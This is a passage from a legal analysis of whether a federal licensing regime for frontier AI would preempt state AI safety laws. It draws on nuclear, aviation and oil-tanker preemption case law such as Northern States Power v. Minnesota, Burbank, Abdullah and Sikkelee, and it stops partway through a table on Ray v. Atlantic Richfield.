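A company that wanted to build a reactor first applied to the AEC for a construction permit, submitting its proposed site and a preliminary design. The AEC's staff reviewed the application, as did the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert panel that Congress wrote into the Act in 1957. After a public hearing, the AEC could issue the permit.

The permit did not let the company start the reactor. For that it needed an operating license, which the AEC granted only if the finished plant matched the approved design and met the safety rules. The people at the controls needed licenses of their own. (Since 1989 a company has been able to apply for a combined license covering both construction and operation.)

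Federal standards then applied to the plant for as long as it ran, including limits on how much radioactive material it could release into air and water. The AEC could inspect the plant, order changes, and suspend or revoke the license. Today the NRC keeps two inspectors on site at every commercial plant, according to Fu and Phillips-Robins. Licenses also expire. The Vermont Yankee plant received a 40-year license in 1972, and the NRC renewed it in 2011 for another 20 years. Because the AEC licensed fuel separately, a company that built a reactor without permission could not have legally fueled it.

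Federal officials approved a nuclear plant's design, construction, staff, fuel, emissions and waste, so a state safety rule on almost any of these would have covered something they had already decided. A frontier AI agency that tested a model only once, before release, would leave far more of the developer's conduct unexamined.

### Minnesota's stricter limits

In 1967, the utility Northern States Power received a federal permit to build a reactor at Monticello, Minnesota, on the Mississippi River. It also applied for a waste disposal permit from the Minnesota Pollution Control Agency, which issued one in May 1969 with limits on radioactive liquids and gases. According to a note in the Michigan Law Review, *Jurisdiction–Atomic Energy–Federal Pre-emption and State Regulation of Radioactive Air Pollution*, Minnesota allowed only about 2 percent of the discharges that the AEC allowed. The company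 said it could not run the plant economically under those limits, and it sued that August.

The two sides agreed on the facts. They also agreed that the Act did not expressly give the AEC sole authority over radioactive releases, which ruled out express preemption. Both accepted that Minnesota's rules covered the same subject as the AEC's but were substantially stricter. A plant that met Minnesota's limits would also have met the federal ones, so the company could obey both, which ruled out the simplest kind of conflict. The remaining question was whether Congress had implied that only the AEC could set the limits.

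The company won in *Northern States Power Co. v. Minnesota* (1970), in which the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota relied on the 1954 Act and the 1959 amendment together. Four other states and two Michigan agencies supported Minnesota on appeal, but the Eighth Circuit affirmed the decision two to one in September 1971.

Matthes, writing for the majority, reasoned that if states could already regulate radiation hazards alongside the AEC, Congress had no need to provide in section 274 that a state "shall have authority" once it signed an agreement. The phrase "other than protection against radiation hazards" in subsection (k) would also have been pointless. Minnesota argued that subsection (c) only stopped the AEC from giving up its own role over reactors, and did not stop a state from regulating them too. Matthes rejected this because he thought section 274 as a whole showed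 that Congress assumed the AEC alone regulated radiation unless a state had signed an agreement.

The legislative history also supported exclusive federal authority over safety. The Joint Committee wrote in its report that nuclear materials should be regulated "by the Commission, or by the State and local governments, but not by both". An earlier AEC draft would have let states adopt and enforce their own radiation standards in areas that the AEC regulated, but that proposal was dropped before Congress acted. This is unusually good evidence, because legislators had a version with shared authority available and enacted one without it. The AEC had also issued a formal interpretation by its general counsel, which concluded that states had no power to regulate reactor releases on grounds of radiological safety.

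Minnesota tried to narrow the question by describing its rule as pollution control, a traditional state job, and arguing that the AEC's other powers over reactors were irrelevant. Matthes called this a "microcosmic approach". The amount of radioactive waste a plant releases depends on how the company designs, builds and runs it, so a state that controlled the releases would in effect control the design.

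He also found that Minnesota's rules were an obstacle to federal purposes. Congress wanted both to protect the public and to encourage the industry, and he worried that states might be overprotective and needlessly hold back nuclear power. Northern sold electricity in several states through a connected network, so local rules looked like a national problem. The Minnesota decision therefore rests on this obstacle as well as on field preemption, which is what lawyers usually cite it for.

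Minnesota might have lost even on a narrower reading. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Preemption Under the Atomic Energy Act* (2011), subsection (k) alone could have voided the state's limits, because they were meant to protect people from radiation. By relying on subsection (c) as well, the majority put all reactor construction and operation under exclusive federal control.

### The dissent and the silence in the Act

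Judge Van Oosterhout agreed that Congress could have excluded the states, but he didn't think it had done so clearly enough. He read the federal standards as a minimum that states could raise but not lower. He noted that the states already controlled every other pollutant from a nuclear plant, so the majority's reading would still leave the company with more than one pollution regulator.

Van Oosterhout's best evidence was an exchange at the 1959 hearings. The committee's lawyer, Mr. Toll, asked whether the bill should define federal and state authority over reactors more explicitly. Robert Lowenstein, a lawyer for the AEC, replied that it was practically impossible to write an exact boundary into the bill and that he would rather leave the question to the courts. Representative Durham objected that Congress should be as clear as it could, to avoid litigation. Congress did not add the clarification.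 Van Oosterhout concluded that the omission was deliberate and that a court should not supply words that Congress had considered and left out.

But Lowenstein also testified that, in the AEC's view, the Act already excluded the states from licensing reactors, and the majority cited that testimony. He wanted courts to settle where the boundary lay, not to have the AEC and the states share the field. The majority has the stronger argument, mainly because the committee's report was so explicit. Without the report, the case would have been close, and a judge who gives little weight to committee reports, as several current Supreme Court Justices do, might well side with Van Oosterhout today.

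The Supreme Court affirmed in 1972 without writing an opinion. Such an affirmance settles the result without endorsing the lower court's reasons, so the Court did not give its own account of the nuclear field until a later case.

### The field as the Supreme Court described it

In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until a federal agency had approved a demonstrated way of disposing of high-level nuclear waste. Two utilities sued. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983 in *Pacific Gas & Elec. v. Energy Resources Comm'n*, but Justice Byron White wrote that the federal government had occupied "the entire field of nuclear safety concerns", except for the limited powers it had expressly given to the states. The states kept their traditional authority over electric utilities, including questions of a new plant's need, reliability, and cost.

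The Court accepted California's explanation that it was worried about the cost of nuclear waste, not its danger. Some Justices have since criticized this inquiry into the state's motive. Oddly, the ruling meant California could stop every new reactor for economic reasons but could not require a thicker containment wall on a reactor it allowed.

White explained this partly through history. States had regulated electric utilities for decades, and every state had an agency for the purpose, so he applied the presumption against preemption to their economic decisions. He contrasted this with nuclear technology, which had been a federal monopoly until 1954. In effect, the states kept the economic authority over utilities that they had held before nuclear power existed.

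Seven years later the U.S. Supreme Court limited the preempted field in the case of Vera English, a laboratory technician at a General Electric nuclear fuel plant in North Carolina. English had complained to her managers and to the NRC that coworkers were not cleaning up radioactive spills. When nobody acted, she left a contaminated table uncleaned and marked the spots with red tape. The company removed her from the laboratory and eventually ended her employment. She missed the 30-day deadline for a federal whistleblower complaint, so she sued under state law for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

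General Electric argued that her suit fell within the field of nuclear safety. Blackmun, writing for a unanimous Court, disagreed and held that a state law without a safety motive falls within that field only if it has a "direct and substantial effect" on radiological safety decisions by those who build or run nuclear facilities. Minimum wage laws affect how a nuclear company spends its money, and so perhaps indirectly its safety, but nobody thinks Congress displaced them. Suits like English's might lead a company to handle complaints differently, but he found the effect on radiation levels too remote.

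Blackmun's test would help states keep laws that protect employees of AI companies who report dangers, even if a court found that federal licensing occupied the field of frontier-model safety. It would help less with the laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to publish safety frameworks. A state that can fine a developer for breaking the developer's own rules on dangerous capabilities has a fairly direct effect on its safety decisions.

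*State Authority to Regulate Nuclear Power* (Heflin, 2023) discusses at length four nuclear cases that the Supreme Court decided with an opinion, and the state law survived in all four. Two were the cases on the California ban and English's claim. In the third, *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp.* (1984), the Court allowed punitive damages for a plutonium leak. In the fourth, *Virginia Uranium*, Gorsuch reasoned in the lead opinion that the Act does not regulate mining.

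Lower courts have strengthened federal preemption of nuclear safety law. Jason Heflin, an attorney at the Congressional Research Service, describes three federal appeals decisions since 2004 that struck down state laws. Utah required its own licenses for storing spent fuel, Washington tried to stop new waste from arriving at the leaking Hanford site until the old waste was cleaned up, and Vermont required its legislature's approval before the Vermont Yankee nuclear plant could keep running. So a state that openly regulates radiation hazards will probably lose in court.

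### What the license did not prove by itself

Federal licensing alone explains little of why states have no room to regulate nuclear safety. The Chicago grain exchange needed federal permission, which the Secretary of Agriculture could withdraw, yet Illinois could still regulate it. Blackmun wrote in English's case that even a detailed federal scheme does not ordinarily imply that states are excluded. A court has to find something more in the particular statute.

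Most of the basis for displacing state safety rules under the Atomic Energy Act came from section 274. The Act has no general clause barring such rules, but in 1959 Congress used section 274 to describe how a state could acquire power over some radiation hazards, name the powers that no state could acquire, and preserve state authority for other purposes. Those provisions make sense only if the states already lacked authority over radiation. An AI statute that created a license without mentioning the states would contain no similar provisions.

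The committee report removed doubts about how to read section 274, but without that section it probably could not have supported a finding that federal law occupied the field. The earlier federal monopoly made exclusive federal control more plausible, since Congress in 1954 was letting private companies into a federal activity and could set the terms of entry, but it doesn't prove that those terms excluded the states. Federal ownership of the fuel had ended by the time Minnesota lost its case, so preemption cannot have depended on continued federal ownership.

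Discharge limits were hard to separate from reactor design because the AEC had approved the design. If the AEC had licensed reactors without regulating their emissions, Minnesota could have argued that its own limits filled a gap.

### Would the 1954 Act have been enough?

Some of the judges' language suggests that the states had already lost authority over nuclear safety in 1954, and that the 1959 amendment only confirmed it. Matthes reasoned that Congress gave up its monopoly on ownership in 1954 but kept control of radiation hazards, because it allowed private ownership only if companies obeyed the federal rules. Blackmun wrote that Congress had contemplated no significant role for the states in the security, health and safety matters that the AEC licensed. The AEC had long taken the same position. *Atoms and the Law*, a treatise that Matthes quoted, called the licensing scheme extraordinarily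 pervasive, and probably more pervasive than any in the comparable Supreme Court cases it discussed.

No court decision from before 1959 settles whether the 1954 Act alone barred states from regulating nuclear safety. The Minnesota case and the Supreme Court's nuclear cases all came later, and the judges read the 1954 Act together with the 1959 amendment. Matthes drew his most precise arguments from section 274, which the amendment added. Congress's wish to "clarify" responsibilities suggests that they were not entirely clear before. The AEC probably didn't consider a state role out of the question either, since it drafted a bill giving states a share of radiation regulation.

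Using the 1959 amendment to prove what the 1954 Act meant is also somewhat circular. A later Congress's opinion of an earlier statute usually counts for little. But Congress passed the 1959 amendment on the assumption that states had no power over radiation hazards, and even if that assumption was wrong, the amendment may have made it true.

The 1954 Act alone would probably have stopped a state from requiring its own reactor safety license, because the state would have been deciding a question the AEC had already decided. Its effect on stricter state limits on discharges is much less certain, because those limits resemble ordinary rules on air and water pollution, and the presumption against preemption would have favored Minnesota. A court today would probably be even more reluctant to find preemption, given the 2026 decision in *Hencely*, which requires a statute or a significant conflict.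 The Atomic Energy Act is therefore weak support for the claim that a licensing law by itself would displace state AI laws.

### How frontier AI differs

In 1954, Congress opened the government's nuclear monopoly to private companies. Private companies already develop frontier models, so a federal license would restrict something they already do. A developer could still argue that the license sets out all of its duties, but not that its business exists only by federal permission.

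The order of events also differs. Federal control of nuclear energy came before there was a private industry for states to regulate, whereas California, New York and Illinois already have statutes on frontier AI. If Congress licenses frontier AI without mentioning those statutes, its silence will be harder to read as an assumption that states have no role. Congress might have thought the license obviously displaced the state laws, or it might have left them alone because it could not agree on preemption.

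The AEC could enforce a reactor license partly by controlling the fuel, but the government doesn't own what goes into a frontier model. Developers buy or rent chips, collect data, and pay for electricity, all of which have many uses outside AI. An AI agency could be given some authority over large computing clusters, but withdrawing a license would not recover copies of a model's weights that someone had already made. This weakness might strengthen the policy case for strict federal control. But the lack of control like the AEC's suggests that the federal government has not occupied the field, which favors the states.

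Frontier models also have far more uses than reactors. One model may write software, answer medical questions and screen job applicants, and states regulate medicine and employment. Fu and Phillips-Robins therefore think the case for federal regulation varies. In their view, it is strongest for the development of general-purpose models and for extreme risks such as biological weapons, because the market is national and federal agencies can more easily hire experts. For uses of AI in housing or insurance, they expect states to know more about local conditions.

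Congress drew a similar boundary in 1959, when it kept reactors under federal control and let states take over the regulation of radioisotopes. That division is harder to apply to AI because the same model that helps a hospital with its paperwork may also be able to help someone make a pathogen. A court could limit the preempted field to catastrophic risks from frontier models, but that would still cover the main subject of all three state laws.

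In an AI licensing law, Congress could reproduce some of the evidence that nuclear law preempts state safety rules, but not the early federal monopoly on nuclear technology. It could list powers that the agency must never hand to a state, preserve state laws for purposes other than catastrophic risk, and explain in a committee report that no developer should answer to two safety regulators. A court would then have good grounds to find that federal law occupies the field, even without an express preemption clause.

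### The argument for an atomic-style regime

Some people would like Congress to copy the nuclear scheme. In The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025), Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic, of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, compare competition with China over AI to the early Cold War. They argue that a country facing a powerful rival and a disruptive technology needs clear, centralized rules that encourage commercial development. They credit the 1954 Act with letting private companies commercialize nuclear technology under one federal regulator, and with helping the United States lead in its civilian and military uses.

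The comparison between AI and nuclear power makes most sense for national security. A state attorney general has little information about foreign weapons programs, and one state's decision about a powerful model could affect the whole country. In 1971, Judge Matthes similarly feared that a few overprotective states could hold back a national industry.

After an early surge, the nuclear industry went through a long period with very little construction. Heflin attributes this at least partly to politics, costs, economic conditions and reactor accidents, so central regulation was not the only cause. But having a single regulator did not prevent it, and Fu and Phillips-Robins note that critics blame the NRC for burdens that slowed innovation more than safety required. They warn that a single AI regulator could become a bottleneck in the same way. Developers who want to escape three sets of state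 rules might find that a federal license delays their models more than all three combined.

These are reasons for Congress to choose exclusive federal control, but they wouldn't show a court that Congress had chosen it. De La Bruyère and Picarsic's argument would matter in a preemption case mainly if Congress adopted it in a statute's text, or at least in its introductory findings.

### Nuclear secrets produced by AI

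The Atomic Energy Act may already restrict some AI outputs. Zhang and Henderson's *AI "Born Secret"?* examines the act's rules on "restricted data", a category that includes information about the design of nuclear weapons. An official has to classify most government secrets, but restricted data is classified as soon as anyone creates it, even someone outside the government using only public sources. Anyone who shares it commits a crime if they intend to injure the United States or have reason to believe that someone will use it to do so. The attorney general can also ask a court to block a disclosure in advance.

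The main precedent is *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). A magazine planned to publish an article by Howard Morland, a writer who had worked out how a hydrogen bomb works by using interviews and public material. The government argued that the article was dangerous because it combined ideas that nobody had published together before. A federal judge temporarily blocked publication. A language model also combines public information, so Zhang and Henderson think a model that explained how to build a nuclear weapon could well be communicating restricted data.

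Under this reading, the Act would apply differently to closed and open models. If a developer keeps the weights private and can filter the model's outputs, perhaps only those outputs would count as restricted data. If it publishes weights from which users can extract the information, the weights themselves might count, and the developer could not take them back. This reading is untested, and the ruling in the magazine case doesn't bind other courts.

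Zhang and Henderson add that the Act could already preempt state rules on nuclear information from AI. Because the Act has no savings clause, they write, the federal government may have exclusive authority over this risk. They were writing about the vetoed SB 1047, but the same question arises for the three current state laws, which also cover nuclear weapons.

The missing savings clause is a weak argument for preemption, since the presumption against preemption already protects state law when a statute has no such clause. A developer would do better to rely on the federal interest in keeping nuclear weapons designs secret, which is one of the strongest federal interests. Even if a court accepted that argument, the preempted field would cover only nuclear secrets, so most of each state law would survive, including its provisions on biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

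Conflict preemption seems a more likely problem. Illinois entitles an auditor to see unredacted records. If those records contained restricted data, federal law could forbid the developer to show them to an auditor without the right clearance. The developer would then have to withhold those records, but the rest of the audit could go ahead.

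## Aviation: federal certification and a field whose edges are disputed

The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 gave one agency, now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), authority over the safety of civil aircraft. It has no general clause on state safety rules, whereas the Atomic Energy Act has section 274, which courts used to determine what states could do about radiation. Several federal appeals courts have still held that federal law occupies a field of aviation safety, but they disagree about where that field ends, especially whether it covers aircraft design as well as operation. This disagreement matters for state AI laws because a federal agency that approved AI models before release would be doing something close to approving designs.

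### What the FAA approves

A company needs a *type certificate* before it can market a new airplane or engine it has designed. The Second Circuit explained in *Jones v. Goodrich Pump & Engine Control Systems, Inc.* (2023) that the FAA issues one if the product's design, manufacture and performance are sound and the product meets the agency's minimum standards. A *production certificate* then lets the company make copies if its factory can reliably reproduce the approved design. Each finished aircraft also needs an *airworthiness certificate*, which the FAA issues if the aircraft matches the approved design and is in condition to fly safely.

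After approval, the manufacturer must still report serious failures and defects to the FAA, generally within 24 hours of determining that one has occurred, and must get new approval for any major design change. The FAA can order owners to inspect or repair their aircraft before flying them again.

| Aviation requirement | What it covers | Nearest equivalent for a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | The design | Approval before release, based on tests of the model and its safeguards |
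| Production certificate | The factory and its quality checks | Approval of the developer's security and release process |
| Airworthiness certificate | One particular aircraft | Approval of one particular deployment, since copies of a model's weights are identical |
| Defect reports | Failures found after approval | Incident reports, as under the three state laws |

Manufacturers run the tests for FAA certification and FAA staff spot-check the work, as the Supreme Court described in *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984). The agency has also let manufacturers' employees do much of the checking, a practice that drew heavy criticism after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. An AI agency would probably depend on developers at least as much. The less closely an agency examines a product, the harder it is to argue that its approval settled every safety question.

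The FAA regulates aircraft, and it also licenses pilots, writes flight rules and directs air traffic. The case for exclusive federal control began with these operating rules.

### The night curfew at Burbank

Burbank, California, barred jets from taking off from Hollywood-Burbank Airport between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. The curfew affected only one regularly scheduled flight, an 11:30 p.m. Sunday departure for San Diego. Five Justices of the U.S. Supreme Court struck it down in *City of Burbank v. Lockheed Air Terminal* (1973). Justice Douglas, who had written the 1947 warehouse opinion, conceded that no federal provision expressly preempted the curfew and that noise control was a deep-rooted state power, but he held that federal law occupied the field of aircraft noise.

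He reasoned in part that federal noise regulation had become pervasive. Congress had told the FAA in 1968 to write noise rules. The Noise Control Act of 1972 added a role for the Environmental Protection Agency and made noise standards a condition of certifying new types of aircraft. President Nixon signed that Act after the lower courts had ruled against Burbank.

Douglas's argument about traffic was better. If many cities adopted curfews, airlines would bunch their flights into the hours just before them, which would worsen congestion and increase noise when it bothered people most. The FAA also managed flights as a single network, sometimes holding planes on the ground at Burbank to relieve crowding elsewhere. It had rejected a similar restriction at Los Angeles in 1960. The federal government's lawyer argued for the city but admitted that states could not manage airspace. Douglas called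 this a "fatal concession" because a curfew is a way of managing airspace.

Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the four dissenters, replied that Congress in 1958 had worried about collisions, not noise. He read the 1968 law as an effort to make aircraft quieter, which left cities free to decide when their airports were open. Committee reports on the 1972 Act also stated that it would not change the division of power between federal and local governments. Rehnquist found the outcome peculiar because the majority had declined to decide whether a city could impose a curfew on an airport it owned, and Hollywood-Burbank was probably the only privately owned airport in the country that served certified airlines.

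The dissent read the legislative history better. Douglas relied on speeches by two members of Congress, even though the Senate had passed an express preemption section that never became law. Current Justices would probably give those speeches little weight, but his argument about air traffic doesn't depend on them. A developer who relied on *Burbank* would similarly need to show that state AI rules that look harmless one at a time would disrupt a national system if many states adopted them.

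### Turbulence, blood clots and a handrail

*Burbank* left open how much of aviation safety only the federal government could regulate. The Third Circuit gave a very broad answer in *Abdullah v. American Airlines, Inc.* (1999). The case arose from an August 1991 flight from New York to San Juan that hit severe turbulence. The first officer had noticed the weather, switched on the seatbelt sign and warned the flight attendants, but nobody warned the passengers, and the pilot did not change course. A jury in the Virgin Islands awarded the injured passengers more than $2 million under local negligence law.

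Judge Roth held that the jury should have applied a federal standard of care, because federal law occupied "the entire field of aviation safety". She found that standard in an FAA rule against operating an aircraft "in a careless or reckless manner". The passengers could still collect damages under local law if the airline had broken the federal rule. Roth based this division partly on her court's decisions on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, which had also separated the standard of care from the remedy.

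If a court applied *Abdullah*'s approach to frontier AI, a person harmed by a model could sue under state law but would have to prove that the developer broke a federal standard. That compromise would do little to protect the statutes in California, New York and Illinois, because they set standards of conduct and let the state penalize violations, and *Abdullah* reserved standards to the federal government.

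In *Montalvo v. Spirit Airlines* (2007), the Ninth Circuit adopted Roth's approach, with a harsher result for passengers. Fourteen plaintiffs sued airlines for failing to warn them about deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that can form in the leg during a long flight. FAA rules required warnings about smoking, seatbelts and much else, but not about clots. Chief Judge Mary Schroeder concluded that the airlines therefore had no duty to warn about them. Otherwise, she reasoned, each state could require any announcement it wanted on every plane that landed or took off there.

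Schroeder inferred largely from the FAA's regulations that federal law occupied the field. She wrote that Congress had authorized the agency to set exclusive safety standards, and that the agency had issued so many that its intention to displace state law was clear. On that reasoning, an AI agency might begin by sharing power with the states and occupy the field years later just by writing detailed rules. Thomas's doubts in the Roundup case about agencies displacing state law would count against that reasoning.

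The Ninth Circuit narrowed this approach in *Martin v. Midwest Express* (2009). A passenger who fell from an airplane's stairs claimed they were defective because they had only one handrail. Judge Alex Kozinski concluded that state law governed her claim because the FAA had written almost no rules about such stairs. He read *Montalvo* to mean that pervasive federal rules on a particular subject, such as passenger warnings, displace state law on that subject. In 2010 the Third Circuit likewise held that the federal field of aviation safety it had recognized did not include a crew's supervision of passengers leaving a plane after landing.

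The FAA had no rule about warning of blood clots or about a second handrail, yet state law was preempted in *Montalvo* and survived in *Martin*. Kozinski could reconcile the two cases only by describing the subject of *Montalvo* as warnings in general. If he had described it as medical risks to seated passengers, it would have seemed as free of federal rules as the design of the stairs. The same difficulty would arise if an AI agency wrote detailed rules on testing models for help with biological weapons but none on protecting model weights from theft. Under *Martin*, a state could argue that it was still free to regulate weight security. A developer would answer that the relevant subject was catastrophic risk, which the agency had regulated heavily.

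### The design of an engine

David Sikkelee died in 2005 when the Cessna he was flying crashed after takeoff in North Carolina. His widow sued the engine's manufacturer, Lycoming, over the carburetor's design. The trial court largely ruled for Lycoming, reasoning that the engine's type certificate showed that the design met the federal standard of care. In *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive* (2016), the Third Circuit reversed and held that the field it had recognized in *Abdullah* did not extend to product liability.

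Judge Cheryl Krause started from the presumption against preemption, since states had long held manufacturers responsible for defective products. She then compared the federal rules for pilots with those for aircraft design. Pilots must follow a general rule against carelessness, which a jury can apply to almost any flight. The design rules are mostly technical specifications for particular components, and Krause found no general duty of care in them that could replace state law. Congress had also described the FAA's rules as "minimum standards".

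Krause's best evidence was a later statute, the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994, which barred most lawsuits over accidents involving small planes once the plane or the defective part was more than 18 years old. That time limit would have made little sense if federal law had already displaced state design claims. She reached this conclusion even though the FAA had told the court that federal standards governed aircraft design too.

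Lycoming then argued conflict preemption, saying that it could not have changed the carburetor without the FAA's permission and so could not have obeyed a state duty to use a safer design. The trial court agreed, but the Third Circuit reversed again in 2018. According to LexBlog, the majority required the manufacturer to show that the FAA would have refused the change, which Lycoming could not do. According to vLex's *Sikkelee Round Two*, the dissenting judge thought that needing permission was enough to make compliance impossible. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2020, according to Kreindler's *Supreme Court Turns Down Sikkelee*, which left the lower courts to work out the limits of preemption.

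A licensed AI developer could make the same argument. If it needed federal approval to retrain a model or change its safeguards, it could claim that no state could hold it responsible for failing to do so. Under the majority's approach, it would first have to show that the agency would have rejected the improvement.

### Rulings since *Sikkelee*

The courts have not settled on Krause's distinction. Corwin, in *The Case for Federal Preemption*, lists the Second, Sixth, Ninth and Tenth Circuits as having adopted *Abdullah*, but not all of them have dealt with design. The Sixth Circuit relied on *Abdullah* to reject a claim that the maker of a helicopter gyroscope had failed to warn of defects (Mahoney 2022). In December 2024 the Tenth Circuit (2024) decided a suit by two passengers over the handling of an in-flight emergency. It held that the federal "careless or reckless" rule displaced Oklahoma's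 standard for common carriers, according to View from the Wing's *Where Does Federal Law End On An Airline Trip And State Law*. That case concerned operations, so Krause could have reached the same result.

In *Jones*, the Second Circuit considered claims over the deaths of two Army pilots in a 2011 helicopter crash, which their families blamed on the module that controlled fuel flow to the engine. The engine had an FAA type certificate because the Army's contract required one. But Congress had limited the FAA's safety authority to civil aircraft, and the court held that a contract could not extend the preempted field beyond what Congress intended. Kreindler's *Aviation Federal Preemption and Products Liability Standards* notes that the ruling left open whether the field includes civil aircraft design. By the same logic, an AI developer could not escape state law by volunteering a model for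 federal testing.

New York's courts disagree. *Fabia v Power Auth. of the State of N.Y* (2026) concerned a helicopter co-pilot who jumped from about 75 feet after his aircraft hit the power lines its crew was repairing. The Appellate Division, Second Department, held that the field covers both design and operation. It dismissed his strict liability claims but let his negligence claims continue under the federal standard. The Third Department had allowed similar claims by a lineman working on a platform outside a helicopter.

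The reasoning in *Fabia* could make state AI laws harder to defend. The judges held that the test was whether the claims would interfere with federal *regulation* of air safety, not with safety itself. FAA rules make the pilot the final authority on a flight, and a contractor worried about state liability might start giving the pilot instructions. If a court applied this test to Illinois's audit requirement, the state could not win just by proving that audits make models safer.

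In two drone cases, by contrast, courts found that federal law did not occupy the field. Newton, Massachusetts, required owners to register their drones with the city and restricted flights over private and public land. In *Singer v. City of Newton* (2017), a federal district judge found that the FAA had left room for local drone rules, but he struck down the challenged provisions because they conflicted with federal law. Newton had banned flights below 400 feet over private land without the owner's permission, while the FAA generally kept small drones below 400 feet, so the two rules together left almost nowhere to fly. In *National Press Photographers Association v. McCraw* (2024), the Fifth Circuit found no conflict and upheld Texas's limits on low drone flights over places such as prisons and stadiums.

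Drones and airliners share the same national airspace and are regulated by the same agency. Yet operating rules for shared airspace don't always create an occupied field, or Newton's ordinance would have been preempted on that ground alone. The difference seems to be that federal officials treated low flights over homes and prisons as partly a local matter. An AI agency's statements about the role of the states could similarly affect whether federal licensing displaces state law.

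### What Congress preserved and what it displaced

The 1958 Act also contained a savings clause, which preserved existing remedies "at common law or by statute". The clause could be read as preserving all of state negligence law, since a remedy normally comes with the standard that triggers it. In *Abdullah*, the Third Circuit read it more narrowly, as preserving the right to damages but not the state's definition of carelessness. Under either reading, it is hard to argue that federal law abolished lawsuits over air accidents, but the clause gives little protection to a state regulation that no injured person is trying to enforce. The three state AI laws consist mostly of regulations of that kind.

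A state can also argue that Congress knew how to displace state law and chose to do so only for economic matters, because the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 has an express clause on prices, routes and services. The Tenth Circuit accepted a version of this argument in a 1993 case about the design of a pilot's seat, according to Kreindler's *History of Preemption in Aviation*. Roth rejected it in *Abdullah* because the 1978 Act dealt with economic deregulation. She was probably right that a clause written twenty years later for a different purpose is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 1958. But if Congress created an AI license and an express preemption clause in the same bill, each would be evidence of what the other was supposed to do.

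The economic clause can still affect safety claims. In *Day v. SkyWest Airlines* (2022), the Tenth Circuit let a passenger sue after a flight attendant hit her with a beverage cart, because ordinary carelessness like this is not "related to" a price, route or service. The claim about cramped seats in *Montalvo* was harder to separate from price. The airlines argued that more legroom meant fewer seats and higher fares, and the Ninth Circuit sent the claim back for evidence on whether the effect would be significant. If Congress barred state laws related to the price or availability of AI models, developers could make the same argument against a state law requiring an expensive audit.

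### A model as an aircraft in flight

A deployed frontier model is like an airliner in that its developer runs it continuously and serves people in every state at once. Contradictory state rules on when to suspend the model, or on which requests it must refuse, could be as hard to follow as contradictory flight rules. A court that accepted this comparison would look to *Burbank* and *Montalvo* and would probably define the field broadly. That would put state rules on incident reporting, weight security and models used inside the company at risk.

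But flights compete for runways in a way that AI models do not. Burbank's curfew would have pushed flights into other hours and affected other airports, whereas an incident report filed in Sacramento does not affect a developer's operations in Texas. Three reporting deadlines are a nuisance, but a developer can meet all of them by following the shortest. The airspace comparison works better for a state order that changes how a model behaves, because a developer may find it impractical to run a separate version for one state. Aviation also differs in that Congress has declared national sovereignty over the airspace by statute, and no comparable declaration covers computing.

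### A model as a certified design

If the agency instead tested a finished model once, approved it for release, and then had little to do with it, the license would seem more like a type certificate. States could then cite *Sikkelee* to argue that federal approval sets a minimum, so state duties to design and test a model carefully survive unless they conflict with federal law.

*Sikkelee* helps state legislatures less than it first appears to, however. The case concerned whether a widow could sue after a crash. It did not address whether Pennsylvania could inspect engine designs before Lycoming sold them, and a state that tried would be in a much weaker position because it would be repeating the FAA's job. Illinois's yearly audit falls somewhere between a lawsuit and a pre-sale inspection, since it doesn't stop a release but puts duties on developers before anyone is hurt. A state negligence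 suit over a dangerous model would therefore have a better chance of surviving preemption than the audit would.

The comparison also fails because AI developers work differently from aircraft manufacturers. A certified engine can stay largely unchanged for decades, while a developer may change a model's safeguards, tools or weights within weeks of release. Aircraft manufacturers usually sell their planes to airlines, but most frontier developers run the models they build. A published safety framework covers both building and running a model, so a judge who applied Krause's distinction would have to split one document. Pre-release risk assessments would count as design and weight security as operation. Incident reports could count as either, since they resemble a manufacturer's defect reports as much as an airline's records. The distinction is easier to apply to a developer that publishes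 its weights, because other people then run the model.

### Why aviation may be closer than nuclear power

Private inventors started aviation, and states were the first to regulate it. Connecticut began registering aircraft and licensing pilots in 1911, fifteen years before Congress passed its first general law on aviation safety. Frontier AI has followed a similar order, whereas nuclear power started with the federal government. Aircraft makers, like AI developers, also sell a general-purpose product in a national market.

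The legal evidence from aviation is also a better match. If an AI licensing act didn't mention the states, courts would have to infer the preempted field from the license, the agency's rules and the problems state laws might cause, much as they have in aviation. They would probably reach mixed results. More than fifty years after *Burbank*, judges still disagree about whether a plane's design lies inside the field, and an AI developer could face similar uncertainty for a long time.

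Nuclear power is still the better comparison for the scale of possible harm. A plane crash kills a limited number of people, and the FAA has been able to improve its rules by studying accidents. The state AI laws address disasters so severe that nobody wants to wait for one before improving the rules. A court that thought this danger called for a single regulator from the start might find the nuclear cases more persuasive, even though the AI industry looks much more like the aviation industry.

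## Oil tankers and locomotives: narrow fields and unused federal power

In the aviation cases, judges had to infer the limits of the federal field mostly from the FAA's rules and practice. Congress gave them more guidance on oil tankers in the Ports and Waterways Safety Act of 1972. The Act has two differently worded titles, and the Supreme Court held that federal law occupies the field under one but leaves the states some power under the other.

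Congress passed the Act after the supertanker *Torrey Canyon* spilled 120,000 tons of crude oil off Cornwall, England, in 1967. Title I concerns traffic in ports. It lets the Coast Guard set traffic lanes, size and speed limits and other operating conditions, but doesn't require it to. Title II concerns the tankers themselves. Federal officials "shall establish" rules on their design, construction and operation, and a tanker may not carry oil until those officials certify it. A Senate committee compared Title I to making highways safer and Title II to making cars safer.

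### Washington's rules for Puget Sound

Washington passed its own tanker law in 1975 to protect Puget Sound. Atlantic Richfield, an oil company with a refinery there, sued on the day the law took effect, and a three-judge court struck down all of it. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ray v. Atlantic Richfield Co* (1978), Justice White took the rules one at a time. (Ship sizes are in deadweight tons, a measure of carrying capacity.)

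| Washington's rule | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tankers of 40,000 to 125,000 tons must have double bottoms, twin propellers, two radars and a minimum engine power | Preempted | Title II reserves tanker design to federal officials |
| Tankers of that size without those features must use tug escorts | Survived | The Coast Guard had not yet decided about tugs under Title I |
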